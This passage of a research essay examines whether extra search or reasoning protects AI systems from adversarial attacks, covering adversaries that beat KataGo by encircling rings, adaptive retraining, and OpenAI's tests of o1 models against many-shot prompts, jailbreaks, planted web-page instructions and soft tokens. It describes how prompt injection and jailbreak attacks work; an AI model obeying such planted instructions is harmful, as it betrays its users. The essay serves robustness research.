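Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the most recent moves as well as the stones on the board, so adding stones gives it a history in which it has just made a seemingly poor move, which it would rarely have seen in training. Lan and colleagues' results partly support this objection. They found that the policy attack often succeeded because the network relied too heavily on the last move. When they averaged its policy output over two orderings of the recent moves, the success rate with one added stone and no search fell from 84% to 58%. With two stones it fell only from 100% to 89%, so the order of moves can't account for most of the failures. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had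 no systematic way to steer a game into these positions.

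## Why success can fall without the victim becoming robust

A high success rate shows that the victim is vulnerable at the search budget tested, but a low one shows only that this particular attack fails there. For example, KataGo beats the pass attack at 32 visits but loses to the cyclic attack at far higher budgets.

Researchers who attack text and image classifiers face the same asymmetry. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) treats a successful attack as unambiguous evidence of vulnerability, but recommends reporting a failed attack alongside the search that produced it rather than as evidence of robustness. Under the definitions in *Get Global Guarantees* (2025), a failed attack means that nobody has found an adversarial example yet. Many image-classifier defences have looked stronger than they were for this reason. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021)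 reports that robustness was overestimated for 13 defences, even though they appeared after testing guidelines had been published. It lists six ways an attack's optimisation can go wrong, each of which makes the victim look more robust than it is.

A failed attack is some evidence that the victim is robust, but its strength depends on how often the method would find a working attack if one existed. Tseng and colleagues trained six adversaries against victims that used no more than about 1,000 visits. Three kept working at much higher visit counts and three didn't, even though each of the victims lost at least a quarter of its games to some adversary at 65,536 visits. If half of all attempts fail against a vulnerable victim, one failure only halves the odds that the victim is vulnerable, for instance from 4:1 to 2:1. Six training runs give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate, but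 they include a clear case where one adversary's results would mislead. Against a version of KataGo hardened against cyclic attacks, two adversaries that won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits won only 4% and 5% at 4,096, while a third won 42% at 65,536.

### A toy model of trap depth

A simple model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that an adversary wins by setting traps, and that a trap is $d$ moves deep if the victim must look $d$ moves ahead to see that its intended move loses. Suppose also that looking $d$ moves ahead takes $5^d$ visits, and that the victim avoids the trap exactly when it has at least that many. A trap of depth 6 then stops working at 15,625 visits, and a trap of depth 8 stops working at 390,625.

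Now suppose the adversary trains against a victim with 1,000 visits. Traps of depth 5 already work every time, so the adversary gains nothing in training by setting deeper ones. It might end up setting traps of depth 5 in 50% of its games, depth 6 in 40% and depth 7 in 10%.

| Victim visits | Trained adversary | Adversary that sets only depth-8 traps |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 100% |
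| 50,000 | 10% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 100% |
| 400,000 | 0% | 0% |

The trained adversary's curve collapses by 100,000 visits, although the depth-8 traps still work perfectly. Search has helped this victim, since the shallow traps no longer catch it. But the curve doesn't show whether deeper traps exist or how hard it would be to set them. Even the zero in the last column rules out only traps up to depth 8.

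*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* provides some experimental support for the exponential cost. It tested UCT on artificial games 20 moves long with two choices at every turn. One opening move won with correct play, while the other looked better on average but let the opponent force a win. When early samples favoured the losing move and the winning plan was short, UCT needed about 148 visits to settle on the winning move if the opponent's refutation was near the top of the tree, about 610 if it was at medium depth, and about 3,800 if it was deep. The paper attributes this increase to the opponent's choice of replies at every other level, since the search has to find an answer to each one.

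In real Go games, the victim's estimate can swing back and forth as a trap closes. *Game analysis*, a page on the website for the KataGo attacks, describes a game at 4,096 visits in which KataGo estimated its winning chances at 91% on move 248, below 1% on move 250 and above 99% on move 254. The estimate swung three more times before the adversary captured the ring at move 273. During these moves the players were fighting a ko, a contest over a repeatable capture in which each side makes threats elsewhere that the other has to answer. Each threat and answer delays the capture by two moves, which probably kept pushing it beyond the depth the search reached.

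### A wrong prediction of the victim's replies

Wang and colleagues give three reasons an attack may win less often against a victim that searches more, even if the victim judges dangerous positions no better. The adversary may predict the victim's replies less accurately, the victim may differ more from the one the adversary trained against, or the victim may enter dangerous positions less often.

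A-MCTS-S ignores KataGo's search when it predicts KataGo's moves. Replacing it with a recursive version, A-MCTS-R, directly tests the effect of the prediction. Whenever the adversary's search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, A-MCTS-R runs a separate KataGo search from that position and continues with the move it selects. If the simulated search has the same budget and settings as the real one, the only remaining prediction error comes from the randomness in KataGo's play.

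A-MCTS-R raised the pass adversary's win rate against KataGo at 8 visits from 15.3% to 87.8%. Both tests used the same two networks and the same budget for KataGo, so the whole difference comes from how the adversary predicts KataGo's moves. With the original prediction, the adversary's win rate fell by 84.7 percentage points between no search and 8 visits. Predicting KataGo's moves correctly removes about six-sevenths of that fall.

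At 16 visits, however, the adversary won only 8% of games even with A-MCTS-R, which a wrong prediction can't explain. FAR AI notes that the pass attack loses when KataGo plays the game out, and 16 visits are apparently enough to make KataGo do so most of the time. The original curve therefore greatly overstated the benefit of search at 8 visits but was roughly right at 16.

The final cyclic adversary gained nothing from A-MCTS-R against KataGo at up to 128 visits, where it was already winning almost every game. An earlier version, which had trained against KataGo at no more than 256 visits, won all its games with A-MCTS-R and fewer without it. A-MCTS-R takes too much compute when KataGo's visit budget is high. An adversary with 600 visits that fully simulated KataGo at 10 million visits could need up to 6 billion visits for a single move.

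Wang and colleagues therefore looked for individual mistakes that a better prediction would have prevented. They reviewed 50 games against KataGo at 1 million visits, and the adversary had lost nine of them. In five of those losses, their Go expert found that the adversary had surrounded a ring and was guaranteed to win with correct play, but then let the ring escape. They returned to the adversary's last winning position in each of the five games and tried A-MCTS-R with different amounts of simulated search. Simulating 10 KataGo visits was enough to find the right move in two of the positions. The other three needed 100, 10,000 and 100,000 visits.

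Even a crude simulation can therefore help against a victim that searches far more. Simulating 100 visits takes the adversary about 60,000 extra visits per move, compared with the million that KataGo uses. In full games against KataGo at 8,192 visits, a weaker version of the adversary also tended to win more often when it simulated more search, although the trend was uneven, with 48 games at each setting. Wang and colleagues also suggest training a network to predict the moves of a searching KataGo, which would take much less compute to run. They would start it from KataGo's weights, which the attacker doesn't have under their threat model.

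The 50 games also help to separate KataGo's mistakes from the adversary's. KataGo lost 41 of them (82%) and reached a lost position in five more that the adversary failed to win, so it made a fatal mistake in at least 46 (92%). The 95% interval for that rate runs from 81% to 98%, which just includes the 97.3% of games that KataGo lost at 4,096 visits. The evidence that KataGo made fewer fatal mistakes at the higher budget is therefore much weaker than the evidence that the adversary won less often.

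### A victim unlike the one in training

The pass adversary's value output was trained on games against KataGo without search, in which taking a corner and waiting for KataGo to pass nearly always wins. It probably overrates the same positions against KataGo at 16 visits, even if the adversary's search predicts every reply correctly. An adversary trained against KataGo at 16 visits might win more than 8% of its games.

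An adversary can win less often against an unfamiliar victim even if that victim is weaker. Wang and colleagues trained one adversary against the strongest KataGo network and another against an older, weaker network, then tested each adversary against both. Across search budgets, each did better against the network it had trained against, so the first adversary won less often against the weaker network. A lower win rate therefore doesn't always mean a more robust victim, since the two adversaries' win rates would rank the networks in opposite orders.

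A larger search budget changes KataGo's moves without changing its weights, so it too can make KataGo unfamiliar to the adversary. The cyclic adversary trained against KataGo at up to 131,072 visits, far fewer than the 1 million and 10 million used in the tests. Part of the decline from 97.3% may have occurred because the adversary had not practiced against victims that search this much. The most direct check is to train an adversary against KataGo at the higher budget. The same uncertainty arises with reasoning models when an attack prepared at one reasoning level fails at another.

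### Fewer dangerous positions

For the cyclic attack to work, KataGo must first form a ring and then fail to save it. If $r(b)$ is the probability that a ring forms at budget $b$, and $m(b)$ is the probability that KataGo then loses it, the success rate is

$$s(b)=r(b)\,m(b)$$

Suppose that extra search lowers $r$ from 90% to 45% while $m$ stays at 90%. The success rate falls from 81% to about 41%, although KataGo is no better at judging rings. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and is therefore less likely to eat a poisonous one. Forming fewer rings gives KataGo some protection, but an adversary that found a more reliable way to make it form them could bring the success rate back to 81%.

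Avoidance doesn't seem to explain the cyclic adversary's losses at 1,600 visits. The team's Go expert examined ten of them and found a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in every game. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn with correct play, but let it escape. It made some of these mistakes because it predicted that KataGo wouldn't defend. In the other six, KataGo broke through the stones surrounding the ring. KataGo may have detected the danger, but most of these moves were also natural ways to finish a game it was winning easily. Ten games at one budget can't show whether rings become rarer as KataGo searches more, which would require counting the rings at each budget.

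A victim's playing style can protect it even when it misjudges the position. Partway through its training, the cyclic adversary began to win less often against a very early KataGo network, while still consistently beating much stronger ones. None of these networks used search. The expert read a small sample of the games and suspected that the early network judged the positions no better than the stronger ones did, but made more defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of these moves happened to save the group under attack. If more search made KataGo play more cautiously, its win rate could rise for the same reason.

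### Replaying the same position with more search

Giving KataGo the same position at several search budgets avoids all three problems, because the adversary takes no part, nobody has to predict KataGo's replies, and KataGo can't avoid the position. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo, playing with 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the cyclic adversary. The expert found KataGo's last chance to win in each game, choosing positions where the right and wrong moves had clear consequences. The researchers then checked whether KataGo's top-ranked move would win, lose or postpone the decision.

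They ran the same test on six positions with very short traps, in which the adversary could capture the ring three moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it.

| KataGo's visits | Ten positions: winning move | Postponing move | Losing move | Six short traps: winning move |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
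| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

KataGo still misplayed the sixth short trap at 1 million visits and got it right at 2.5 million. Traps of the same length needed from at most 50,000 visits to more than 1 million, so unlike in the toy model, length alone doesn't determine how much search a trap requires.

All 16 positions come from games that KataGo lost at 1,600 visits, so the first row had to be zero and the results could only improve from there. The sample excludes any position that KataGo plays correctly at 1,600 visits but wrongly at 500,000. But this selection doesn't explain the rise from 2 correct answers at 5,000 visits to 13 at 500,000. Eleven positions changed from unsolved to solved, and none changed the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about once in 1,000 tries.

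It is harder to say how often search would rescue KataGo in general. Even if the ten positions were a random sample, 8 out of 10 would be compatible with a true rate from 44% to 97%. They weren't random, and positions with clear-cut moves may be easier than most. The test also doesn't measure how often such positions arise.

### Do the surviving traps go deeper?

Wang and colleagues also measured how far ahead the capture lay. They randomly chose 25 wins by the earlier adversary against KataGo at 1,600 visits and 25 by the final adversary against KataGo at 10 million, replacing one unusually complicated game. For each game, they counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to win until the fastest possible capture, including any delaying moves KataGo played. The average was 6.36 moves at the lower budget and 8.36 at the higher, a difference with a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 3.6 moves (t-test,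 $p=0.014$).

Wang and colleagues suggest that the adversary learned to set deeper traps as it trained against stronger search. But KataGo at 10 million visits may also escape the shallow traps, leaving only the deeper ones among the adversary's wins. They argue that this selection effect can't be large because the adversary still wins about three-quarters of its games, but the effect appears large in their own data. Six of the 25 traps at the lower budget were only three moves long, while none at the higher budget was shorter than five. Removing those six raises the lower-budget average from 6.36 to 7.42, which accounts for about half the difference between the two averages. The adversary may well have learned to set deeper traps too, but we can't tell how much each effect contributed because the comparison changes both the adversary and the budget.

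Some traps are beyond any practical amount of search. Wang and colleagues took five positions from randomly chosen games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, each at KataGo's last chance to win, and gave it 1 billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five. According to *Game analysis*, KataGo had lost the original games by between 97.5 and 189.5 points, so none was close enough for a tiny misjudgement to decide the result.

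Five positions are very few, but they suggest that the cyclic attack's curve may flatten at high budgets. Extending the straight line fitted earlier to the win rates gives the adversary a win rate of about 33% at 1 billion visits, down from the 82% measured at 1 million. If that drop came entirely from KataGo finding the right move at its last chance, KataGo should solve about 60% of such positions, and the chance of it solving none of five would be about 1%. In a real game KataGo could also escape by playing differently earlier, so the adversary's win rate at 1 billion visits may still be much lower than 82%.

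Search did help KataGo. At 500,000 visits, it found winning moves that it had missed at 5,000 visits on the same boards. But the raw win rates couldn't show how much search helped. At 8 visits, KataGo looked nearly safe from a pass attack by this measure, yet the attack won 87.8% of games once the adversary predicted KataGo's replies correctly.

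## Retraining the attack against victims that search more

An adversary that correctly predicts KataGo's replies can still steer towards positions that KataGo misplays only when it searches less. The adversary needs more training to stop doing this, so the most direct way to test a victim's robustness at a larger search budget is to train an attack against it at that budget.

### A different best response at each budget

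*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers et al., 2022) explains the theory. If one player in a two-player game follows a fixed policy, the other can treat that player as part of the environment and faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem. The solution is the best response, the policy that does best against that opponent. KataGo uses the same weights at 4,096 and 65,536 visits but chooses different moves, so the best response can differ between the two budgets. The win rate of the best response at each budget gives the best-attack curve for an attacker with unlimited resources.

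Researchers have computed exact best responses in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with roughly $10^{14}$ decision points. Go has about $10^{170}$, so a trained Go adversary can only approximate the best response. Its win rate is a lower bound on what the best response would achieve, and the bound can be very loose. *Approximate Exploitability* gives an example from poker using local best response, a simple attack that looks a short way ahead and estimates the rest with a hand-written rule. Against one fixed program, the attack won between 496 and 3,763 thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand, depending on which actions the experimenters let it consider. Against another, its results ranged from a loss of 867 to a gain of 46, so an unlucky choice of actions would have made an exploitable program look safe.

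To measure robustness this way, an experimenter can train adversaries $a_1,\dots,a_m$ at several victim budgets and then test each of them at every budget. The highest success rate at each budget is

$$L(b)=\max_i\, s_{a_i}(b)$$

If every adversary in the set stays within the cost limit $c$, then $L(b)\le S_c(b)$, and $L(b)$ is at least as high as the curve of any single adversary in the set. If $L(b)$ stays high where an old attack's curve collapses, the victim is still vulnerable and the old attack just fails to exploit it. If $L(b)$ falls too, either the victim has become robust or the training has missed an attack that works.

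Taking the highest of several measured win rates also biases the estimate upward. If ten adversaries each have a true win rate of 50% and each play 50 games, the luckiest will win about 61% of its games on average. The selected adversary should therefore play a fresh set of games, and the curve should show its win rate in those games.

### The precedent from image classifiers

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or re-optimises against the exact defence under test. Research on image classifiers showed why such attacks matter. Some defences did extra computation when classifying an image, such as first cleaning it up or altering it at random. Standard attacks rely on gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would change the classifier's output. The extra steps made those gradients useless, so the attacks failed and the defences looked robust. In 2018 Athalye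 and colleagues built attacks that worked around the missing gradients and broke most of the recent defences they examined. In 2022 Croce and colleagues examined defences that run an optimisation at test time and found that none was significantly more robust than an ordinary defence once the attacks took the extra computation into account.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) extends the argument to language models, concluding that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. An attacker can usually study a defence before choosing an attack, but a test that reuses a fixed set of old attacks doesn't account for this advantage.

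### Raising the victim's budget in steps

Training an adversary directly against a victim with a large search budget rarely works. In the toy model of traps, an adversary that sets traps of depth 5 to 7 loses every game to a victim with 100,000 visits, so training has no successful traps to reinforce. Against a victim with 50,000 visits, the same adversary wins the 10% of games in which it sets a depth-7 trap, and training can make those traps more common. Depth-8 traps are then easier to learn.

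Wang and colleagues used a curriculum of this kind to train the cyclic adversary, which first played an early KataGo network without search. Whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, they moved it to a harder victim. They went through later networks first, then gave the strongest network larger search budgets, up to 131,072 visits. In their later study, Tseng and colleagues usually set the threshold at 75% and raised it to 90% once the victim reached about 512 visits. Games against a victim that searches more take longer to generate, so training used less compute if the adversary learned as much as possible at the lower budget first.

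The closest thing to a direct test of the curriculum is a comparison between two versions of the cyclic adversary. Wang and colleagues found that an earlier, weaker version, which had trained against KataGo at no more than 256 visits, lost its effectiveness faster than the final version as KataGo searched more. This fits the idea that training against higher search budgets helps the attack stay effective as the victim searches more, but the final version had also trained for longer overall, and nobody has separated the two effects.

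Timbers and colleagues also raised the victim's search budget in steps when they trained their adversary against a copy of AlphaZero. The adversary's win rate fell from 90% without search to 65% at 800 visits, which is roughly a fivefold drop in its odds of winning. Wang and colleagues estimate that the copy plays at least as well as a top-200 professional at 800 visits. The pass attack was not trained against victims that search. Even when it predicted KataGo's replies correctly, its win rate fell from 99.9% without search to about 88% at 8 visits, which cut its odds by a factor of more than 100. The two attacks exploit different programs, so the contrast is only suggestive.

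Like A-MCTS-S, the method in *Approximate Exploitability* queries the victim's policy during the adversary's search. If the victim is too slow for this, the attacker can train a faster imitation and query that instead. A poor imitation produces a weaker adversary, but that adversary's win rate against the real victim is still a valid lower bound on the victim's exploitability. Shortcuts in training therefore don't invalidate the result, as long as the final test uses the real victim at its full search budget.

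### KataGo learns about rings

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adversarial training, which trains a system on attacks against it. The developer started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions with a cyclic attack under way. As Go players found other versions of the attack, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

The original cyclic adversary lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network using just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained it for another 1,155 GPU-days against the newer networks, and it won 47% of 400 games when the victim used 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40, or 17.5%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 33%. It still won by capturing rings, though in a slightly different way.

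The same thing happened a year later. Tseng and colleagues trained a new cyclic adversary that won 65% of games against a December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. They told KataGo's developer, who added positions from this attack to the training data in February 2024. By May, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then went back to the adversary from May 2023 and trained it against the new network for 293 GPU-days, after which it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The new attack builds a larger, more oblong ring.

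Tseng and colleagues also tried a different network architecture. KataGo's usual network is convolutional and passes information between neighbouring points, and KataGo's developer suspected that this caused the miscounted liberties. A vision transformer lets distant parts of the board exchange information directly. They trained a Go program with one and estimated that it played at roughly the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits. The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The convolutional design therefore can't fully explain the weakness, although a deeper transformer might still avoid it.

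| Victim | An existing adversary | A retrained adversary | Retrained adversary's total training compute, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---:|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

The last share is so large because the transformer trained for only 563 GPU-days, compared with about 41,500 for the May 2024 network. The totals also include all the adversary's training before it first played the new victim.

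In each row, an existing attack failed completely or almost completely, and a retrained one then succeeded at the same budget or a much larger one. Tseng and colleagues conclude that none of their defences withstood adaptive attacks. These results show that testing a changed victim with only an old attack can be very misleading. They don't isolate the effect of more search, however, because the victims' weights also differ from the original's. The most informative case for that effect is a single network attacked by three adversaries.

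### Three attacks on one hardened network

Tseng and colleagues built this network, which they call v9, through nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, KataGo trained until its win rate against the latest adversary levelled off. About 18% of its games were against that adversary and the rest were self-play. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. At 256 visits, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training against.

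The final network, v9, beat all the adversaries from the earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues then attacked it with three more. One, a9, continued the series. The other two simulated an attack by an outsider who had v9 but none of the intermediate versions of KataGo. They named one the atari adversary because it leaves many of its stones in atari, where the opponent could capture them on the next move. The other is the stalling adversary, which passes for its first few moves.

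| Adversary | Starting point | Total training, GPU-days | Share of v9's training compute | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Atari | Early version of the original adversary | 1,401 | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Stalling | Original cyclic adversary | 2,434 | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
| a9 | Adversary from round eight | 7,337 | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |

a9 won more than half its games against v9 at 4,096 visits, where the atari and stalling attacks failed. Without that result, v9 would look safe. Those two attacks began from different networks and play different openings, yet their win rates collapsed over the same range of budgets, which would look like independent confirmation that search fixes the weakness.

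The rates of decline differ even more than the win rates. The atari adversary's odds of winning fell by a factor of about 100 between 512 and 4,096 visits. At KataGo's usual gain of 148 Elo points per doubling, an ordinary opponent's odds would fall by a factor of 13 over that range, so search was unusually effective against this attack. a9's odds halved between 4,096 and 65,536 visits, while an ordinary opponent's would fall by a factor of about 30. Both adversaries faced the same v9 weights, so a steep curve can describe one attack accurately without showing much about the victim.

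The adversaries used 600 visits per move, so they might have beaten v9 at 512 visits just by searching more. Tseng and colleagues checked this by reducing the adversaries' search. At 64 visits, the stalling adversary won as often as it had at 600. Without search, the stalling adversary still won some games, and the atari adversary won 13%.

The a9 result does not settle how hard v9 is to attack. If the attacker is limited to 2,500 GPU-days, a9 is ruled out because it took more compute than that, and the highest known win rate at 4,096 visits is the stalling adversary's 5%. An outsider would also lack the intermediate versions of KataGo that a9 trained against. By comparison, the original network lost 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits to an adversary that took 2,223 GPU-days to train. The nine rounds of defence apparently increased the compute needed to find an attack that succeeds at high visit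 counts.

They did much less at low budgets. The atari adversary won over 60% of games against v9 at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days of training, sooner than the original cyclic adversary had learned to beat the original network. The hardening also made v9 somewhat weaker in general play. The original KataGo network wins 66% of games against v9 when both use 4,096 visits, although v9 still plays far better than any human.

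The stalling attack shows how narrowly an adversary can fit its victim. When the adversary plays Black and passes, v9 could pass too and win at once on White's bonus points, but a default KataGo setting prevents this. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the website for the KataGo attacks, switching the setting off defeats this adversary, but training with it off would probably have produced a different one.

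### An attack that search does stop

Some attacks do seem to depend on a small search budget, and the way they work can explain why. Tseng and colleagues found one that doesn't involve rings while attacking the December 2023 network. In this gift attack, KataGo needlessly offers the adversary two stones. After the adversary takes them, a rule against repeating an earlier board position stops KataGo from recapturing one. The adversary uses the extra move to save a large group that should have died.

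The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above 1,024. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the attack works only if KataGo searches the area deeply enough to rate the gift highly, but not deeply enough to reach its consequences. The resulting loss follows within a small, fixed number of moves, so a larger search soon finds it. In a cyclic attack, the fatal mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture, so the adversary can set deeper traps.

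A human player's results fit this explanation. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the same website, reports that the team's Go expert succeeded with the gift attack when KataGo used one visit. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the gift. With the larger ring, the expert beat the same network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

That network also allows a fair comparison of the two kinds of attack:

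| Adversary | Best reported result against the December 2023 network |
|---|---|
| Gift | 91% at 512 visits |
| Cyclic, trained against this network | 65% at 4,096 visits; 27% at 65,536 |
| Cyclic with a larger ring, trained against the May 2024 network | 35% at 65,536 visits |

At 65,536 visits, two cyclic adversaries still won more than a quarter of their games against the December network, so the gift attack's decline would have been a poor guide to the network's safety. The stronger of the two at that budget had trained against a different network, and for far fewer additional GPU-days (293 compared with 1,098). Testing only the adversary trained for the December network would not have revealed the higher win rate.

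The 56% win rate at 65,536 visits was measured against the May 2024 network, so it doesn't extend the gift attack's curve. By then KataGo had trained on positions from the gift attack, which won none of 200 games against the May network at 512 visits. The adversary with the larger ring was still improving when Tseng and colleagues stopped training it because games at higher budgets required too much compute. With more training, it might have won more than 56%.

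KataGo's developers also began releasing larger and stronger networks in May 2024. Tseng and colleagues didn't attack these networks because doing so would have required changes to their software, so we can't assume the 56% applies to them.

### When retraining gets stuck

Retraining can fail even when the victim has a serious weakness. In rounds five, six and eight of the contest that produced v9, the adversaries did poorly once KataGo used 16 visits or more. Each of those three versions of KataGo looked more robust than v9 when judged by its own adversary. Yet a9 later beat all of them at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries were stuck in local minima, meaning they had found an attack that worked a little and kept refining it, although a different attack would have worked much better. Two of the three adversaries had also trained for only about 300 GPU-days.

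Small decisions about the curriculum can produce the same false impression. In round four, Tseng and colleagues moved the adversary from a partly trained opponent to the finished one at 64 visits. It won 3% of games and showed no sign of improving. More training against the partly trained opponent raised its win rate at 64 visits to only 5%. Training went better when they restarted it against the finished opponent at 4 visits and raised the budget from there. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have recorded that the retrained attack failed at 64 visits.

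The gift adversary had similar trouble. Its win rate dropped sharply when Tseng and colleagues raised its victim's budget from 128 to 256 visits too soon, and recovered after they went back to 128. At one stage the adversary also learned to prolong games until they reached the move limit, which happened in 59% of games. The training program then scored the board as it stood, so the adversary could have won on a score that would not have lasted if play had continued. Tseng and colleagues first counted every unfinished game as a loss, which cut the share of unfinished games to 22%. The share fell to zero only after they penalised unfinished games more heavily than the worst ordinary loss.

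Tseng and colleagues tried starting an adversary from KataGo's own weights, which should give it a great advantage in ordinary Go. But its win rate against KataGo stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which time their other adversaries had clearly improved.

a9 and the larger-ring adversary kept working at high budgets, while the atari, stalling and gift adversaries didn't. None of the five had trained against a victim with more than about 1,000 visits, so the highest budget in training can't explain the difference. Tseng and colleagues consider two explanations: the successful adversaries received more training in total, or they started from attacks that already worked against a strong KataGo with plenty of search. The stalling adversary counts against the second explanation because it started from the original cyclic adversary and still failed at 4,096 visits.

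Tseng and colleagues tested their adversaries at 65,536 visits, but they used no more than 512 visits when training the ones that attacked v9. An adversary trained at 4,096 visits or more might beat v9 more often than a9 does. At 65,536 visits, KataGo uses 128 times as many visits per move as at 512, so retraining a full set of attacks would take a great deal of compute.

A failed retraining run is stronger evidence that the victim is robust if the experimenter also reports the starting points, the curriculum and whether the win rate was still rising at the end. If each failure halves the odds that the victim is vulnerable, five independent failures cut those odds by a factor of 32. Five runs from the same starting network would probably miss the same attacks, so their failures would be much weaker evidence.

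It is also hard to know when to stop training. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against KataGo at high search budgets. The atari adversary's progress stalled late in its training, and it couldn't beat v9 at 8,192 visits. Tseng and colleagues could not tell whether it had reached its limit or would have made a similar breakthrough with more training.

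## OpenAI's test of reasoning models given more time to think

An attack on a language model can be a single piece of text, which takes far less compute to produce than a Go adversary. Experimenters can therefore try many attacks at many compute budgets for the victim. In January 2025, OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues ran such tests on o1-preview and o1-mini, two of the company's early reasoning models. On tasks with a clear right answer, attacks often succeeded less as the models reasoned longer, and in many cases they almost never succeeded at the highest budgets.

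The researchers requested more reasoning from the models, as an operator might do to get better answers to ordinary questions, without training them to resist these attacks or telling them what kind of attack to expect. Adversarial training requires examples of the attacks it is supposed to stop, so developers fix known attacks while attackers look for new ones. If longer reasoning helps against attacks in general, it might also help against those nobody has thought of yet.

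### Attacker effort against reasoning effort

Most of the results are grids, with the victim's compute on one axis and the attacker's resources on the other. The colour of each cell shows the attack's success rate. Each row shows how the success rate changes with the victim's compute when the attacker's resources are fixed, and each column shows how much the attacker gains from extra resources when the victim's compute is fixed.

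The simplest tasks were adding or multiplying two-digit numbers (four-digit, according to the figure captions) and solving problems from MATH, a benchmark of harder mathematics. The prompt included an instruction to ignore everything between two markers, and the attacker could write anything there except the closing marker. The attacker tried to make the model answer with 42, with the correct answer plus one, or with seven times the correct answer.

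Other tasks were closer to real use. In one, the model had to answer a factual question using a web page that contained both the answer and planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". OpenAI also tested whether the models followed a clear-cut part of its rules for model behaviour, whether they refused harmful requests, and whether a version of o1 that accepts images could classify misleading pictures.

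| Attack | Resource that the attacker can increase | Adapted to the victim? | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot | Length of the examples | No | Mathematics, rule following, harmful requests |
| Known jailbreaks | None | No | Harmful requests |
| Planted web instructions | Number of instructions | Apparently not | Factual questions |
| Attack program | Number of attempts, up to 25 | Yes | Mathematics, rule following, harmful requests |
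| Human testers | None | Yes | Harmful requests |
| Soft tokens | Number and size of tokens, optimisation steps | Yes | Mathematics |
| Misleading images | None | No, though some were optimised against another model | Image classification |

In a many-shot attack, the attacker fills the prompt with examples of a model doing what the attacker wants, hoping the victim will continue the pattern. In the attack program, a smaller reasoning model writes an attack, receives a description of the victim's response and tries again. Soft tokens replace words with numbers that the attacker optimises directly.

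### Tasks with one right answer

In the many-shot attack on mathematics, more examples raised the success rate, but for any fixed number of examples, the rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. OpenAI published one chain of reasoning in which the model considers following the examples and answering 42. It then concludes that the examples are inside the block it should ignore, multiplies 66 by 53 and correctly answers 3,498.

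Longer reasoning also reduced the success rate of instructions planted in web pages to zero in most settings. In a more complex test, the model read a series of web results with instructions planted in the last one. The success rate fell close to zero once the model used enough compute, and increasing the number of planted instructions from 1 to 256 barely helped the attacker. The researchers suggest that other messages between the last web result and the answer may have weakened the attack, so a better-placed injection might work better. They also left the facts on the web pages unchanged, and reasoning about which instructions to follow wouldn't protect a model from a page that gives a plausible but false date.

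Extra compute helped much less with images. Other researchers had altered some of the pictures to fool Google's Bard. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that these pictures fooled o1 46% of the time, and 39% of the time at the highest compute level shown. It also reports that reasoning helps less against stronger gradient-based and image attacks. Nobody had optimised the pictures against o1, so an attack made for that model could probably succeed well over 39% of the time.

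Some of the curves in the mathematics tests rose before they fell. OpenAI explains that the model needs some compute just to do what the attacker wants. To answer with the correct result plus one, it first has to find the correct result. The success rate at budget $b$ is therefore

$$s(b)=c(b)\,f(b)$$

where $c(b)$ is the probability that the model can work out the attacker's answer and $f(b)$ is the probability that it then gives that answer. The first probability rises with compute and the second should fall. Here is an example with invented numbers:

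| Reasoning budget | Can work out the attacker's answer | Gives it if it can | Attack succeeds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Very low | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Low | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Medium | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| High | 100% | 2% | 2% |

If the attacker wants the answer 42, the model can give it without any calculation, so the attack's success rate falls from the start as the model thinks longer, dropping from 80% to 2%. When the target is seven times the correct answer, the rate first rises from 16% to 30%. A test that covered only the two lowest budgets would suggest that reasoning makes the model easier to attack. The low rate at the smallest budget isn't evidence that the model is robust, since it would probably get the problem wrong even without an attack.

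### Forty human testers

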